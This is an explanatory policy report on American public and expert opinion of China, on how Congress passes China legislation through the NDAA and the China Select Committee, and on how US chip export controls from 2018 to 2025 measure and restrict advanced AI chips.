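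According to Gallup's *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows* (2026), 34% of Americans viewed China favourably in February 2026, more than double the 15% of 2023. The share was 42% among Democrats, 38% among independents and 18% among Republicans. Gallup's total may differ from Pew's because the two firms reach people differently. In spring 2020, Pew found 27% favourable by telephone but 19% in the panel it now uses.

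The parties' voters differ more over policy than over their general feelings about China. In a July 2025 survey of 2,148 adults by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 53% favoured "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China over limiting its power, up from 40% a year earlier (*Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition*, 2025). The gap between the parties on that question was the largest since the Council first asked it in 2006.

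| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of China | 34% | 18% | Silver and Clancy, March 2026 |
| China is an enemy | 14% | 44% | Silver and Clancy, January 2026 |
| China's rise is a critical threat | 44% | 66% | Chicago Council on Global Affairs, July 2025 |
| Prefer cooperation to limiting China's power | 66% | 33% | Same survey |
| Raise tariffs on Chinese goods | 14% | 67% | Same survey |
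| Cut trade significantly, even if prices rise | 17% | 57% | Same survey |
| Limit the number of Chinese students | 17% | 68% | Same survey |
| Ban sales of sensitive high-tech products to China | 56% | 83% | Same survey |

A majority of each party supported the ban on high-tech sales, the closest question here to the chip controls, but Democratic support had fallen from 78% to 56% in one year. Republicans and Democrats also agreed that the United States should not let any one country dominate Asia, and majorities of both wanted to avoid a military conflict with China and keep the American lead in technology. The parties remained split over tariffs. Michigan Public (2026) reported in May that three-quarters of Republicans wanted higher tariffs on Chinese goods and 83% of Democrats opposed them.

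Views of China also differ by age, especially among Republicans. In Pew's January survey, 55% of Republicans aged 50 or over called China an enemy, compared with 32% of younger Republicans. Among Democrats the figures were 18% and 10%. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* reports that support for engagement among Gen Z, the youngest adults, rose from 38% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Support rose almost as much among millennials, and from 38% to 48% among baby boomers.

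The Chicago Council suggests that Democrats shifted because they distrust Trump's handling of China, blame tariffs for higher prices, and worry more about American democracy than about Beijing. Dislike of Trump cannot be enough by itself, since the share of Democrats with a favourable view of China fell from 48% to 30% in Pew's telephone polls between 2017 and 2019, during his first term. Prices are a more convincing explanation for 2025, because support for cutting trade with China had already been falling since its 2021 peak and fell in every party group.

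Congress may not follow the public in softening towards China. In February 2018, Gallup found that 53% of Americans viewed China favourably, the highest share since before the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Congress passed its investment and export control laws six months later. Members who took a harder line when most voters viewed China favourably could keep it as voters soften, especially if few people vote on China policy. The 2026 polls better support the narrower claim that a softer policy would do a Democrat less political harm now than in 2020.

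### Officials, experts and the public

Surveys of the general public leave out the people who make policy. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) reports a December 2022 survey that put the same questions to 1,931 members of the public and 1,270 foreign policy experts. The experts were academics, think tank researchers, and officials who had served under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump. Each person rated the threat to American interests from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, on a scale from 0 to 6.

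The officials were about a point more worried about China than everyone else was. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in every group, but the gap was only 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 among the officials. The wider gap among officials counts against the view that politicians have reached a consensus that ordinary voters have yet to join. Security specialists at think tanks were about half a point more worried than others, while East Asia specialists were less worried than their colleagues.

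Lin and Ralston conclude that the consensus was always overstated, even before 2025. Their data only partly support this. The Belt and Road is one of China's less alarming activities, and people unconcerned about a railway in Kenya might still want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. The sample also included former officials but no sitting members of Congress. Still, the survey took place when public opinion of China was close to its worst, so the differences it found probably don't result from the recent thaw.

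### What the parties and the experts disagree about

Trade is the clearest dispute. In Brookings' *Questioning the presumption of a US “consensus” on China policy*, Ali Wyne and Ryan Hass described one camp that would revoke China's normal trading status and separate the two economies, and another that would only reduce dependence on China for vital goods. The second camp disagrees over how far and how fast to go. There are also disputes within parties, and in 2025 and 2026 Republicans fought each other over selling AI chips to China. Voters are more flexible than the tariff figures suggest. In a Chicago Council survey, 66% of them, including majorities of both parties, said they would accept lower tariffs if China reduced its trade surplus.

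The parties also differ on spending. *The US Consensus on China Is Just a Mirage*, published in The Diplomat in 2021, observed that, roughly speaking, Republicans prefer to answer China with military spending and Democrats with support for industry. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, had warned Democrats against presenting government programmes as China policy. The article predicted that the parties would settle on whatever both could accept, which is very often military spending.

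Many of the arguments about alliances concern Taiwan. Some experts want a plain promise to defend the island, while others would keep the policy of discouraging both a Chinese attack and a Taiwanese move towards independence. Some think arms for Ukraine leave too few for Taiwan, and others think abandoning Ukraine would encourage Beijing. Zack Cooper (2021), in *Diverging Perspectives on U.S.-China Relations*, told a congressional commission that experts were judging Trump's first-term strategy by different standards. Those who thought the strategy wrong asked whether it had improved China's behaviour and reduced tension. Those who liked competition but not how Trump carried it out asked whether allies would cooperate with Washington. Trump's defenders asked whether other countries were standing up to China, whatever they thought of the United States. Arguments between these groups tended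 to remain unresolved because a policy could pass one test and fail another.

Both parties in Congress have united over human rights in Xinjiang, but among voters human rights has become more of a Democratic concern. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 53% of Democrats called promoting human rights and democracy in China a very important goal, compared with 30% of Republicans. Democrats were also more supportive of working with China on common problems, by 66% to 23%.

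The disagreement over whether to manage the rivalry or win it depends partly on forecasts. Wyne and Hass noted that people who think China's power has peaked worry most about an attack on Taiwan this decade, and less about long-term competition. Those who think Xi's successor might rule differently have less reason to take large risks now to bring down the Chinese Communist Party. The available evidence can't settle either forecast, so officials who agree about what China has done can still recommend opposite policies.

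### Does the consensus stifle debate?

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, warned in 2021 that the new consensus on China was "distressing and dangerous" because it would make badly needed international cooperation harder. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that agreement is "shallower and wobblier than it appears" and that there should be more room for debate based on expertise. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, has published similar arguments. *China and the perils of bipartisanship*, in its magazine Responsible Statecraft, compares the "wafer-thin" consensus with earlier ones behind the Vietnam War and the war on terror. The institute's paper *A Program for Progressive China Policy* urges the left to help move the US and China off a course towards serious conflict.

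Some critics call the consensus an illusion and others call it oppressive, and both can be right. Legislators may hold quite different views in private, but few will voice doubts if they expect an opponent to call them "soft on China". Carothers and Sun, who think the consensus is real, also expect this competition to appear tough to push policy further. Wyne and Hass argue more narrowly that insisting a consensus exists discourages officials from considering options outside it.

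Lin and Ralston also raise the problem of overconfidence. They cite Jeffrey Friedman's finding that statements national security officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time, and a study that found the same claims repeated uncritically across think tank reports on the Belt and Road in Africa and the Middle East. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show that officials have overrated China, because people can be overconfident about a threat that turns out to be worse than they feared.

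Defenders of the harder line reply that Americans changed their minds for good reasons. The China scholar Elizabeth Economy wrote in 2019 that "U.S. policy has changed because China changed". Carothers and Sun list several things that alarmed senators in 2017 and 2018 besides the stolen technology and the Xinjiang camps, including economic pressure on American allies, China's first overseas naval base, in Djibouti, and its progress in 5G mobile networks. Cooper added that China's reputation had also worsened in many other countries, which Washington groupthink can't easily explain. Carothers and Sun's list also includes the trade war, which the United States started, so not all of it is evidence about Beijing.

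Most critics accept much of this. Lin and Ralston write that the threat is probably real in many ways and inflated in many others. The main dispute is over what American pressure does. Defenders think it limits the harm China can do. Michael Swaine, Jessica Lee and Rachel Esplin Odell, whom Cooper quotes, think it feeds a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive steps look aggressive and provoke a response from the other. Carothers and Sun lean towards the defenders on the origins of the consensus, but they also expect it to make Beijing feel more threatened. They cannot name a concession by China that would reverse the trend.

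Before rating the threat from the Belt and Road, some respondents in Lin and Ralston's study read that China was forgiving African debts, some that the programme benefited everyone, and some that criticism of it was hypocritical. News of debt relief lowered the threat rating by half a point among think tank researchers. The hypocrisy message raised it by about a quarter of a point among former officials and the public. None of the messages reassured the former officials, so conciliatory gestures from Beijing may do least to persuade the people closest to policy.

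## How Congress turns concern about China into law

Most of the hundreds of China bills that members introduce never become law. The few that do often pass as part of a larger bill, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The process usually begins with an investigation or a commission's report. Committees hold hearings, and a few members write a bill and try to get it into the NDAA. Negotiators from the House and Senate then agree on one text, the president signs it, and an agency writes the rules that companies have to follow. Opponents can stop a measure at almost any stage. Some of their best chances come in private talks late in the process, where nobody has to cast a vote that looks soft on China.

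### The commissions and the China Select Committee

In October 2000, Congress made China's low-tariff trading status permanent and set up two commissions. It created the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which monitors human rights and the rule of law, in the trade law itself, partly to win over members who were uneasy about the trade vote. It used that year's defence bill to create the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which studies how trade with China affects national security. In 2018, Congress used the defence bill again to set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The AI commission's final report, in March 2021, urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

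| Body | Members | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional-Executive Commission on China (since 2000) | Senators, House members and administration officials | Hold hearings, report each year, keep a database of political prisoners |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (since 2000) | Twelve people from outside Congress, whom party leaders appoint | Hold hearings, report each year with recommendations |
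| National Security Commission on AI (2018–2021) | Fifteen experts, mostly from technology companies, universities and government | Advise Congress and the president (now closed) |
| China Select Committee (since 2023) | Up to 24 House members | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, recommend policy to other committees |

The House created the China Select Committee on 10 January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. According to Chivvis and Miller, 146 Democrats voted in favour, and all the no votes came from Democrats who feared a partisan exercise. The founding resolution, *H. Res. 11* (2023), gave the committee authority only to investigate and recommend policy, so it cannot amend or vote on bills. It must send its legislative proposals to the permanent standing committees, which handle bills, within 30 days of adopting them.

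Mike Gallagher, the first chairman of the House select committee on China, opened its first hearing in prime time by calling the contest with China "an existential struggle". On the same day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In new Congress, a bipartisan push to take on China*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The committee's chairman asked why BIS had approved more than $23 billion in licences for sales to blacklisted Chinese companies in a single quarter. Gallagher's panel could only criticise those licences, while Foreign Affairs could write a bill to change how BIS granted them.

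The Select Committee has found ways around this limit. Some of its members also sit on Foreign Affairs, and its staff draft bills for members to introduce. In 2023 it recommended ten steps to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, including more long-range missiles in Asia and better joint training with Taiwan's forces. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, cast the only vote against the recommendations. Chivvis and Miller found many of the recommendations in the House and Senate versions of the next NDAA.

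The committee's other tool is publicity. ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* describes its livestreamed hearings, published reports and open letters to companies such as Apple and BlackRock. One business representative compared the committee's attention to falling under the "eye of Sauron". The committee's investigators found that Chinese tax programmes support exports of fentanyl ingredients, and its pressure led the Department of Homeland Security to inspect more small packages. Its leading members also helped write the 2024 law on TikTok. The Biden administration often took the committee into account when drawing up its China policies.

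The Nation (2026) argues that the Select Committee on the CCP has exceeded its mandate and become an enforcement body that bullies universities and businesses. The committee can't fine anyone or forbid a sale, but its *Committee Rules* let the chairman issue subpoenas without a vote of the members. A company that receives a hostile letter may drop a Chinese partner without waiting to see whether Congress passes anything. Supporters think this shows the committee is working well, but the critics have a point that such a company has nowhere to appeal.

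Bipartisan agreement is also easier to reach on a recommendation than on a law. ChinaFile reported that some Democrats nearly revolted when Republicans on the panel wanted to recommend ending China's normal trading status, but enough of them eventually went along with the recommendation, which changed no tariffs.

### Getting into the defence bill

A bill on China goes first to the committee that handles its subject. In the House, Foreign Affairs handles export controls and Financial Services handles investment. In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles both. The chair decides which bills the committee considers, and most bills die because the chair never brings them up.

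Sponsors who face a reluctant chair, or who can't get time for a separate vote, turn to the NDAA. Each chamber's Armed Services committee writes a version every year, and other members offer amendments, many only loosely connected to defence. Chivvis and Miller counted 32 mentions of China in the NDAA for fiscal 2018 and 268 in the fiscal 2023 version. This is a crude measure, since one request for a Pentagon report can mention the country a dozen times, but it gives an idea of how much China-related legislation now goes through this bill.

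Votes on the NDAA are poor evidence of what members think about China. The House first passed its fiscal 2024 version by 219 to 210, with four Democrats in favour. Democrats objected to provisions that restricted travel for abortions, care for transgender troops and diversity programmes. Many voted for the bill after Republicans dropped the strictest of these provisions. The Diplomat's *Does the 2024 US Defense Policy Bill Signify Bipartisan Agreement on China?* notes that Republicans presented the result as a compromise focused on countering China, while most of the Democrats who voted for it said little about containing China.

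Once each chamber has passed its version, leaders of the Armed Services committees negotiate a common text, mostly in private. They usually want other committees to agree to the provisions in their areas, so a chair who lost a vote on an amendment gets another chance to remove it. Members then vote on the whole text and cannot amend it. In December 2025, negotiators left out the GAIN AI Act, a Senate measure on sales of AI chips.

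The president can veto the final bill, but that means rejecting all of it to get rid of one provision. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the NDAA for reasons largely unrelated to China, and Congress overrode him, the only override of his first term. White House objections have more effect while negotiators are still working on the text, because a friendly member can quietly drop a provision.

A law may do little until an agency acts on it. Nearly three years after the 2018 law required the Commerce Department to control "foundational" technologies, staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission complained that the department had not produced a list of them.

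### ZTE in 2018

The clearest case of Congress failing to overrule a president on China involves ZTE, a Chinese telecom company. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from selling components to ZTE for seven years, in a case that began with ZTE's violations of US sanctions on Iran and North Korea. On 13 May Trump tweeted that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", and his administration soon lifted the ban in exchange for new management and a fine of more than $1 billion.

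Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, responded with an amendment to the NDAA. It would reimpose the restrictions if Trump lifted them before the bill became law, according to *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, from Van Hollen's office. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, cosponsored it. The Senate passed its defence bill with the amendment included. The House bill only barred the federal government from doing business with ZTE, so negotiators had to choose between the two versions.

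They chose the House's approach, despite a letter from a group of senators on 13 July asking them to keep the ban. Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018) reported that some congressional sources blamed the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills cost. The CBO had concluded that the government would lose $1.3 billion from the fine if ZTE were put out of business, and the sources said the money would have to come out of programmes such as retirement and health benefits. Another source said that there were ways to find the money and that Democrats "were happy to use CBO as cover". Several sources said the White House had lobbied heavily against the ban.

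The lobbying probably mattered more than the cost estimate. Congress finds larger sums when its leaders want to, and the estimate gave negotiators a respectable reason to do what the president was already asking. They kept the limits on federal dealings with ZTE and Huawei, which did not threaten Trump's deal with Xi. Rubio said he was shocked, and Schumer accused Republicans of following a weak president, but by then senators could restore the ban only by voting down the whole defence bill.

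### Outbound investment screening, 2018 to 2027

Congress took more than seven years to pass a law on American investment in Chinese technology. The concern went beyond money, because American venture capital firms also bring advice, contacts and recruits, and American manufacturers bring know-how to their joint ventures. Congress had dropped the review of such ventures from its 2018 investment bill, so the resulting law covered only foreign investment in the United States.

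John Cornyn, the Texas Republican behind the 2018 bill, tried again in 2021 with Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat. They proposed a government committee that could review and, if necessary, stop company moves that would shift critical production to China or other rivals. The House put a version into its own competition bill in early 2022. Business groups fought it, and Congress left it out of the semiconductor subsidy law it passed that summer.

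In July 2023 the two senators proposed a weaker version that would only have required investors to notify the government, and the Senate added it to the NDAA by 91 votes to 6. Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who chaired House Financial Services, was among the few open dissenters. He preferred to sanction particular Chinese companies instead of setting rules for American investors, and his opposition kept any outbound investment provision out of the final NDAA that December.

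Biden had already acted without Congress in August 2023, signing an executive order that required the Treasury Department to restrict investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Treasury finished its rule in October 2024, and it took effect on 2 January 2025.

Suppose a venture capital fund in California wants to buy a stake in a Chinese start-up that trains AI models. The fund must determine for itself whether US rules allow the deal, because the government does not review it in advance as it would a Chinese fund's purchase of a sensitive American company. If the start-up is developing a model that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, the fund may not invest. If the figure is lower but above 10²³, the fund may invest but must notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. Treasury also forbids investment in AI meant for military use or mass surveillance,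 regardless of the model's size. It exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, so an ordinary investor can still buy stock in a large Chinese technology company.

Many members still wanted a statute, because Biden's order rested on the president's emergency powers and any later president could have revoked it. Roll Call's *China committee eyes supply chain, biotech as Moolenaar takes helm* (April 2024) reported that the Select Committee was backing a legal ban on investment in Chinese technology and defence companies. That December, House Republican leaders put restrictions on outbound investment into a spending package. Elon Musk, whose businesses the restrictions would probably have affected, helped kill the package, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Supporters of the restrictions mostly had to start again.

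They succeeded a year later, when Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025. It included the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which gives the Treasury programme its own legal basis and extends it beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while the Maduro government lasts, Venezuela, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The act also covers more technologies, including hypersonic systems, and authorises sanctions on some Chinese companies, much as McHenry had wanted. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains that Treasury has until March 2027 to write new rules and that the existing ones apply in the meantime.

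The Senate had a bipartisan consensus by 2023 at the latest, so the consensus that several law firms credited for the COINS Act can't alone explain why the law passed in 2025. The White House had also changed its position. Early in 2025 Trump issued a memorandum that supported wider limits on outbound investment, and the law confirmed a programme that his own Treasury was already running. The ZTE amendment, by contrast, would have reversed a deal that Trump had made himself. These are only two cases, and Congress did pass laws on Hong Kong and Xinjiang that Trump was in no hurry to sign, though he did sign them, and the margins were so large that a veto would probably have failed.

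In June 2026, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who now chairs the Select Committee, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to bring biotechnology under the COINS Act (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The Select Committee cannot vote on the bill, so the bill needs the support of the committees that can.

### Whether the Select Committee survives

The House's China Select Committee expires when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The House adopts new rules at the start of each two-year Congress, and the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) describes how Republicans used the January 2025 package to renew the committee. They also changed its mandate from studying China's "progress" to "countering" the threats it poses. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and the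 committee will end if their rules package leaves it out. Neither the Senate nor the president has a say in that decision.

Gregory Meeks of New York, who expects to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants it to take over the work of the Select Committee on the CCP. He says Foreign Affairs is ready to oversee the administration's China policy, according to Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026), a Taiwanese report. Ro Khanna of California, the select committee's top Democrat, wants to keep the panel, as does its chairman, Moolenaar. In the select committee's 9 November statement, *Moolenaar* (2026), the chairman called the next two years "a critical period" because of the competition over AI and Chinese pressure on American allies.

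In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, Rush Doshi and Michael Wessel argue that Democrats should keep the committee but change its purpose. Doshi worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, and Wessel was an original member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. They concede that the committee has no jurisdiction and overlaps with Foreign Affairs, Armed Services and the two older commissions. But they say it is the only China body in Congress whose members are all legislators, and the only one that can look at trade, technology, defence, finance and human rights together. They credit it with giving other committees a head start on outbound investment, the tariff exemption for small packages and the BIOSECURE Act, which concerns Chinese biotechnology suppliers. Cornyn had been working on outbound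 investment for five years before the committee existed, so on that issue it deserves credit mainly for keeping up the pressure.

Doshi and Wessel propose that the panel spend more time on rebuilding American industry and technology, since it has studied China's actions much more closely than American weaknesses. Andy Kim made a similar complaint in 2024 about Republican colleagues who had voted against the semiconductor subsidy law. Doshi and Wessel also want the panel to prepare for a second surge of subsidised Chinese exports, put human rights back at the centre of policy, repair alliances, and look for realistic ways to cooperate with Beijing on AI, climate change and global health. They suggest changing the panel's name and language to avoid demagoguery and anti-Asian racism.

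Cooperation would be the largest departure, and Republican members may not accept it. Gallagher thought talking too much to Beijing was part of the problem. Meeks may be closer to Doshi and Wessel on cooperation than their disagreement over the panel implies, since he helped lead 26 Democrats in urging AI diplomacy with China in September (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

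The panel stayed bipartisan in its first two years partly by investigating China more than the president. That became harder under Trump. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat on the panel, told NOTUS in early 2025 that Republican colleagues privately shared his worries about Trump's China policy but were too "scared" to voice them in public. A Democratic chair would not hesitate to voice them and could subpoena the administration, which Republicans were slow to do. Fewer Republicans would then probably endorse the panel's findings.

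Moving the work to Foreign Affairs would give it to people who can write export control bills. It would also leave gaps, because Financial Services handles investment and the Ways and Means Committee handles tariffs, and neither would have to cooperate with Meeks. Investigations would suffer less. The two panels jointly questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip sales to China on 1 December 2026, and Meeks told ABC News (*'This is only the beginning'*, 2026) that he would continue the inquiry at Foreign Affairs in the new Congress.

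## How the chip export controls work, 2018 to January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), not Congress, wrote the main controls on advanced chips. It issued them as rules under the 2018 export control law during the Trump and Biden administrations, and most took effect before the public could comment. Companies redesigned their products to comply, and BIS then issued broader rules.

Before 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, American chip companies could sell China a broad range of products and services. The sales earned them money and helped China develop some competitive capabilities. When BIS intervened, it usually targeted particular customers. In February 2015, under Barack Obama, it put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because the university had used American processors in supercomputers that officials believed were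 used for nuclear weapons work.

### Huawei and foreign-made chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in 26 countries and territories to the same list on 16 May 2019. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a federal indictment accusing Huawei of supplying American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence. BIS listed the affiliates because it expected Huawei to buy through them. Washington had distrusted the company for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Huawei and U.S. Law* describes a 2012 House intelligence committee report, after which Congress passed several laws limiting federal spending on Huawei equipment.

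The listing stopped American companies from shipping to Huawei without a licence. It had much less effect on the supply of Huawei's best phone chips, which Huawei designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. US law covered a foreign-made product only if controlled American content made up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%, or if the product came directly from American technology and so fell under the foreign direct product rule. As the law firm Wiley explained in *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, that rule had always been narrow. It applied only when Washington controlled both the American technology and the finished product for national security reasons, and few phone chips met that test.

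In May 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule for Huawei. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* (2020) describes two new categories of foreign-made items under the rule. One covered items, such as chip designs, that Huawei produced with certain American technology or software. The other covered chips that factories abroad made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. TSMC used such equipment, so it needed a licence from Washington to make a Huawei-designed chip and deliver it to Huawei.

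Huawei could still buy phone processors designed by other companies, such as MediaTek in Taiwan. BIS ended this exception in August 2020 with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which applied the rule whenever a seller knew that Huawei was a party to the deal, whoever had designed the chip. BIS also added another 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the changes would prevent Huawei's "attempts to circumvent" the controls.

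Almost every advanced chip factory in the world uses some American equipment, so the rewritten rule let Washington restrict what nearly all of them sold to Huawei. The rule also had a political drawback, because Taiwan and South Korea had no vote on it, and a manufacturer that dislikes taking orders from Washington has a reason to look for machines elsewhere.

Trump's officials added SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to the Entity List in December 2020. Biden's officials added seven Chinese supercomputing organisations in April 2021. By then three administrations had tried to keep American computing technology away from the Chinese military by restricting sales to specific customers.

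### October 2022: a limit on chips for all of China

In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals. He said the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. On 7 October, BIS restricted exports of powerful AI chips to every buyer in China.

The official reasons for the controls were military. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. They thought exporters could no longer be expected to tell civilian buyers from military ones, because China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between the two. This is a good argument for a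 broad rule, but it means that Chinese civilian buyers such as hospitals face the same restrictions as missile laboratories.

BIS needed a number that would separate AI chips from ordinary ones. It took the most operations a chip can perform in a second, in trillions, and multiplied that by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the values the chip works on. Since 2023 BIS has called the result total processing performance (TPP):

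TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The score multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers scores the same. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

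The 2022 rule covered chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. According to Nvidia's data sheet, its A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. The newer H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, far over the limit. The government had already told Nvidia by letter in August that it would need licences to sell both chips to China.

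The condition on connections made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange results. But connections are easy to slow down. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. Its TPP was still 4,992, but the slower connections meant it needed no licence. Nvidia followed it with the H800, a version of the H100 with the same change. Both chips complied with the rules, and Nvidia can hardly be blamed for designing to the published limit.

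As well as restricting individual chips, the October package required a licence for many items bound for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as machines capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations a second at high precision) within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule, which it had already applied to Huawei, to cover advanced chips and supercomputers for all of China, and applied a stricter version to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. It expected about 1,700 more licence applications a year. That is few for such a large market, probably because most sellers would not apply for a licence that BIS presumed it would deny.

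China complained to the World Trade Organization that December. American companies mostly objected to the way BIS had made the rule. Of the 43 public comments BIS received, some said that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule and that nervous companies would stop legal sales too. Others asked for more warning in future. BIS replied that even six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. That answer is convincing for this rule, but it would apply equally to almost any later one, so companies had little reason to expect more warning.

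### October 2023: performance density

A year later BIS conceded that chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well as those above them. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it dropped the condition on connections, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences because of their TPP alone. It also worried that Chinese buyers would simply order more of a smaller chip, so it added a second measure:

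Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only the parts of the chip made with modern, non-flat transistors. BIS then set these limits for chips meant for data centres:

| TPP | Performance density | What a seller to China must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Apply for a licence, which BIS presumes it will deny |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence, which BIS presumes it will deny |
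| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS, which has 25 days to object |

Nvidia's A100, for example, has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of about 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would still be 6.0. Cutting the design into four would lower each chip's TPP to 1,248, which is low enough to avoid these limits. A customer would then need four chips, each with its own set of connections, to match one A100.

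Nvidia responded with the H20, which is about as large as the H100, at 814 square millimetres, but has most of the chip switched off. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit, and its density is about 2.9, under the 3.2 limit. It therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification. In November 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported the specifications of two smaller Nvidia chips for China, the L20 and the L2. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, just under the 3.2 limit, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, just under the 1,600 limit.

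| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Licence for China, October 2022 | Licence for China, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No |

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing power, measured by TPP. But BIS had set no limit on how fast a chip could read its memory, and the H20 read its memory slightly faster than the standard H100. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a company is running a finished model rather than training one. So the rule held back Chinese developers who wanted to train models on Nvidia's newest chips much more than it held back companies that wanted to serve models to customers.

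In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limits to help China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The H20 fitted that description closely, but BIS had not restricted it when she left office thirteen months later. The administration may have considered the H20 weak enough to sell, but if so, Raimondo's threat was much broader than the policy.

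BIS exempted consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,280, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version, with a score of about 4,700, for Chinese gamers.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, though BIS said it would normally approve sales there. BIS had learned that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. Sales to companies headquartered in China now required a licence wherever the chips were delivered. BIS did not restrict remote access, in which a customer in China rents the use of chips located elsewhere, but it asked cloud companies for comments on the issue.

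### Chipmaking equipment, the Netherlands and Japan

Restricting chip sales to China is less effective if China can make the chips itself, so BIS also restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022. It added certain advanced machines to its control list and required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, even a spare part, if the seller knew it was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant the generations known as 16 and 14 nanometres or better. BIS also required Americans to get a licence before helping such a factory, even with foreign machines, so an American engineer at a Dutch company needed one to service its equipment there. ASML soon told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

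BIS was more lenient with factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies, judging their applications case by case. This mattered most to South Korea, because Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China.

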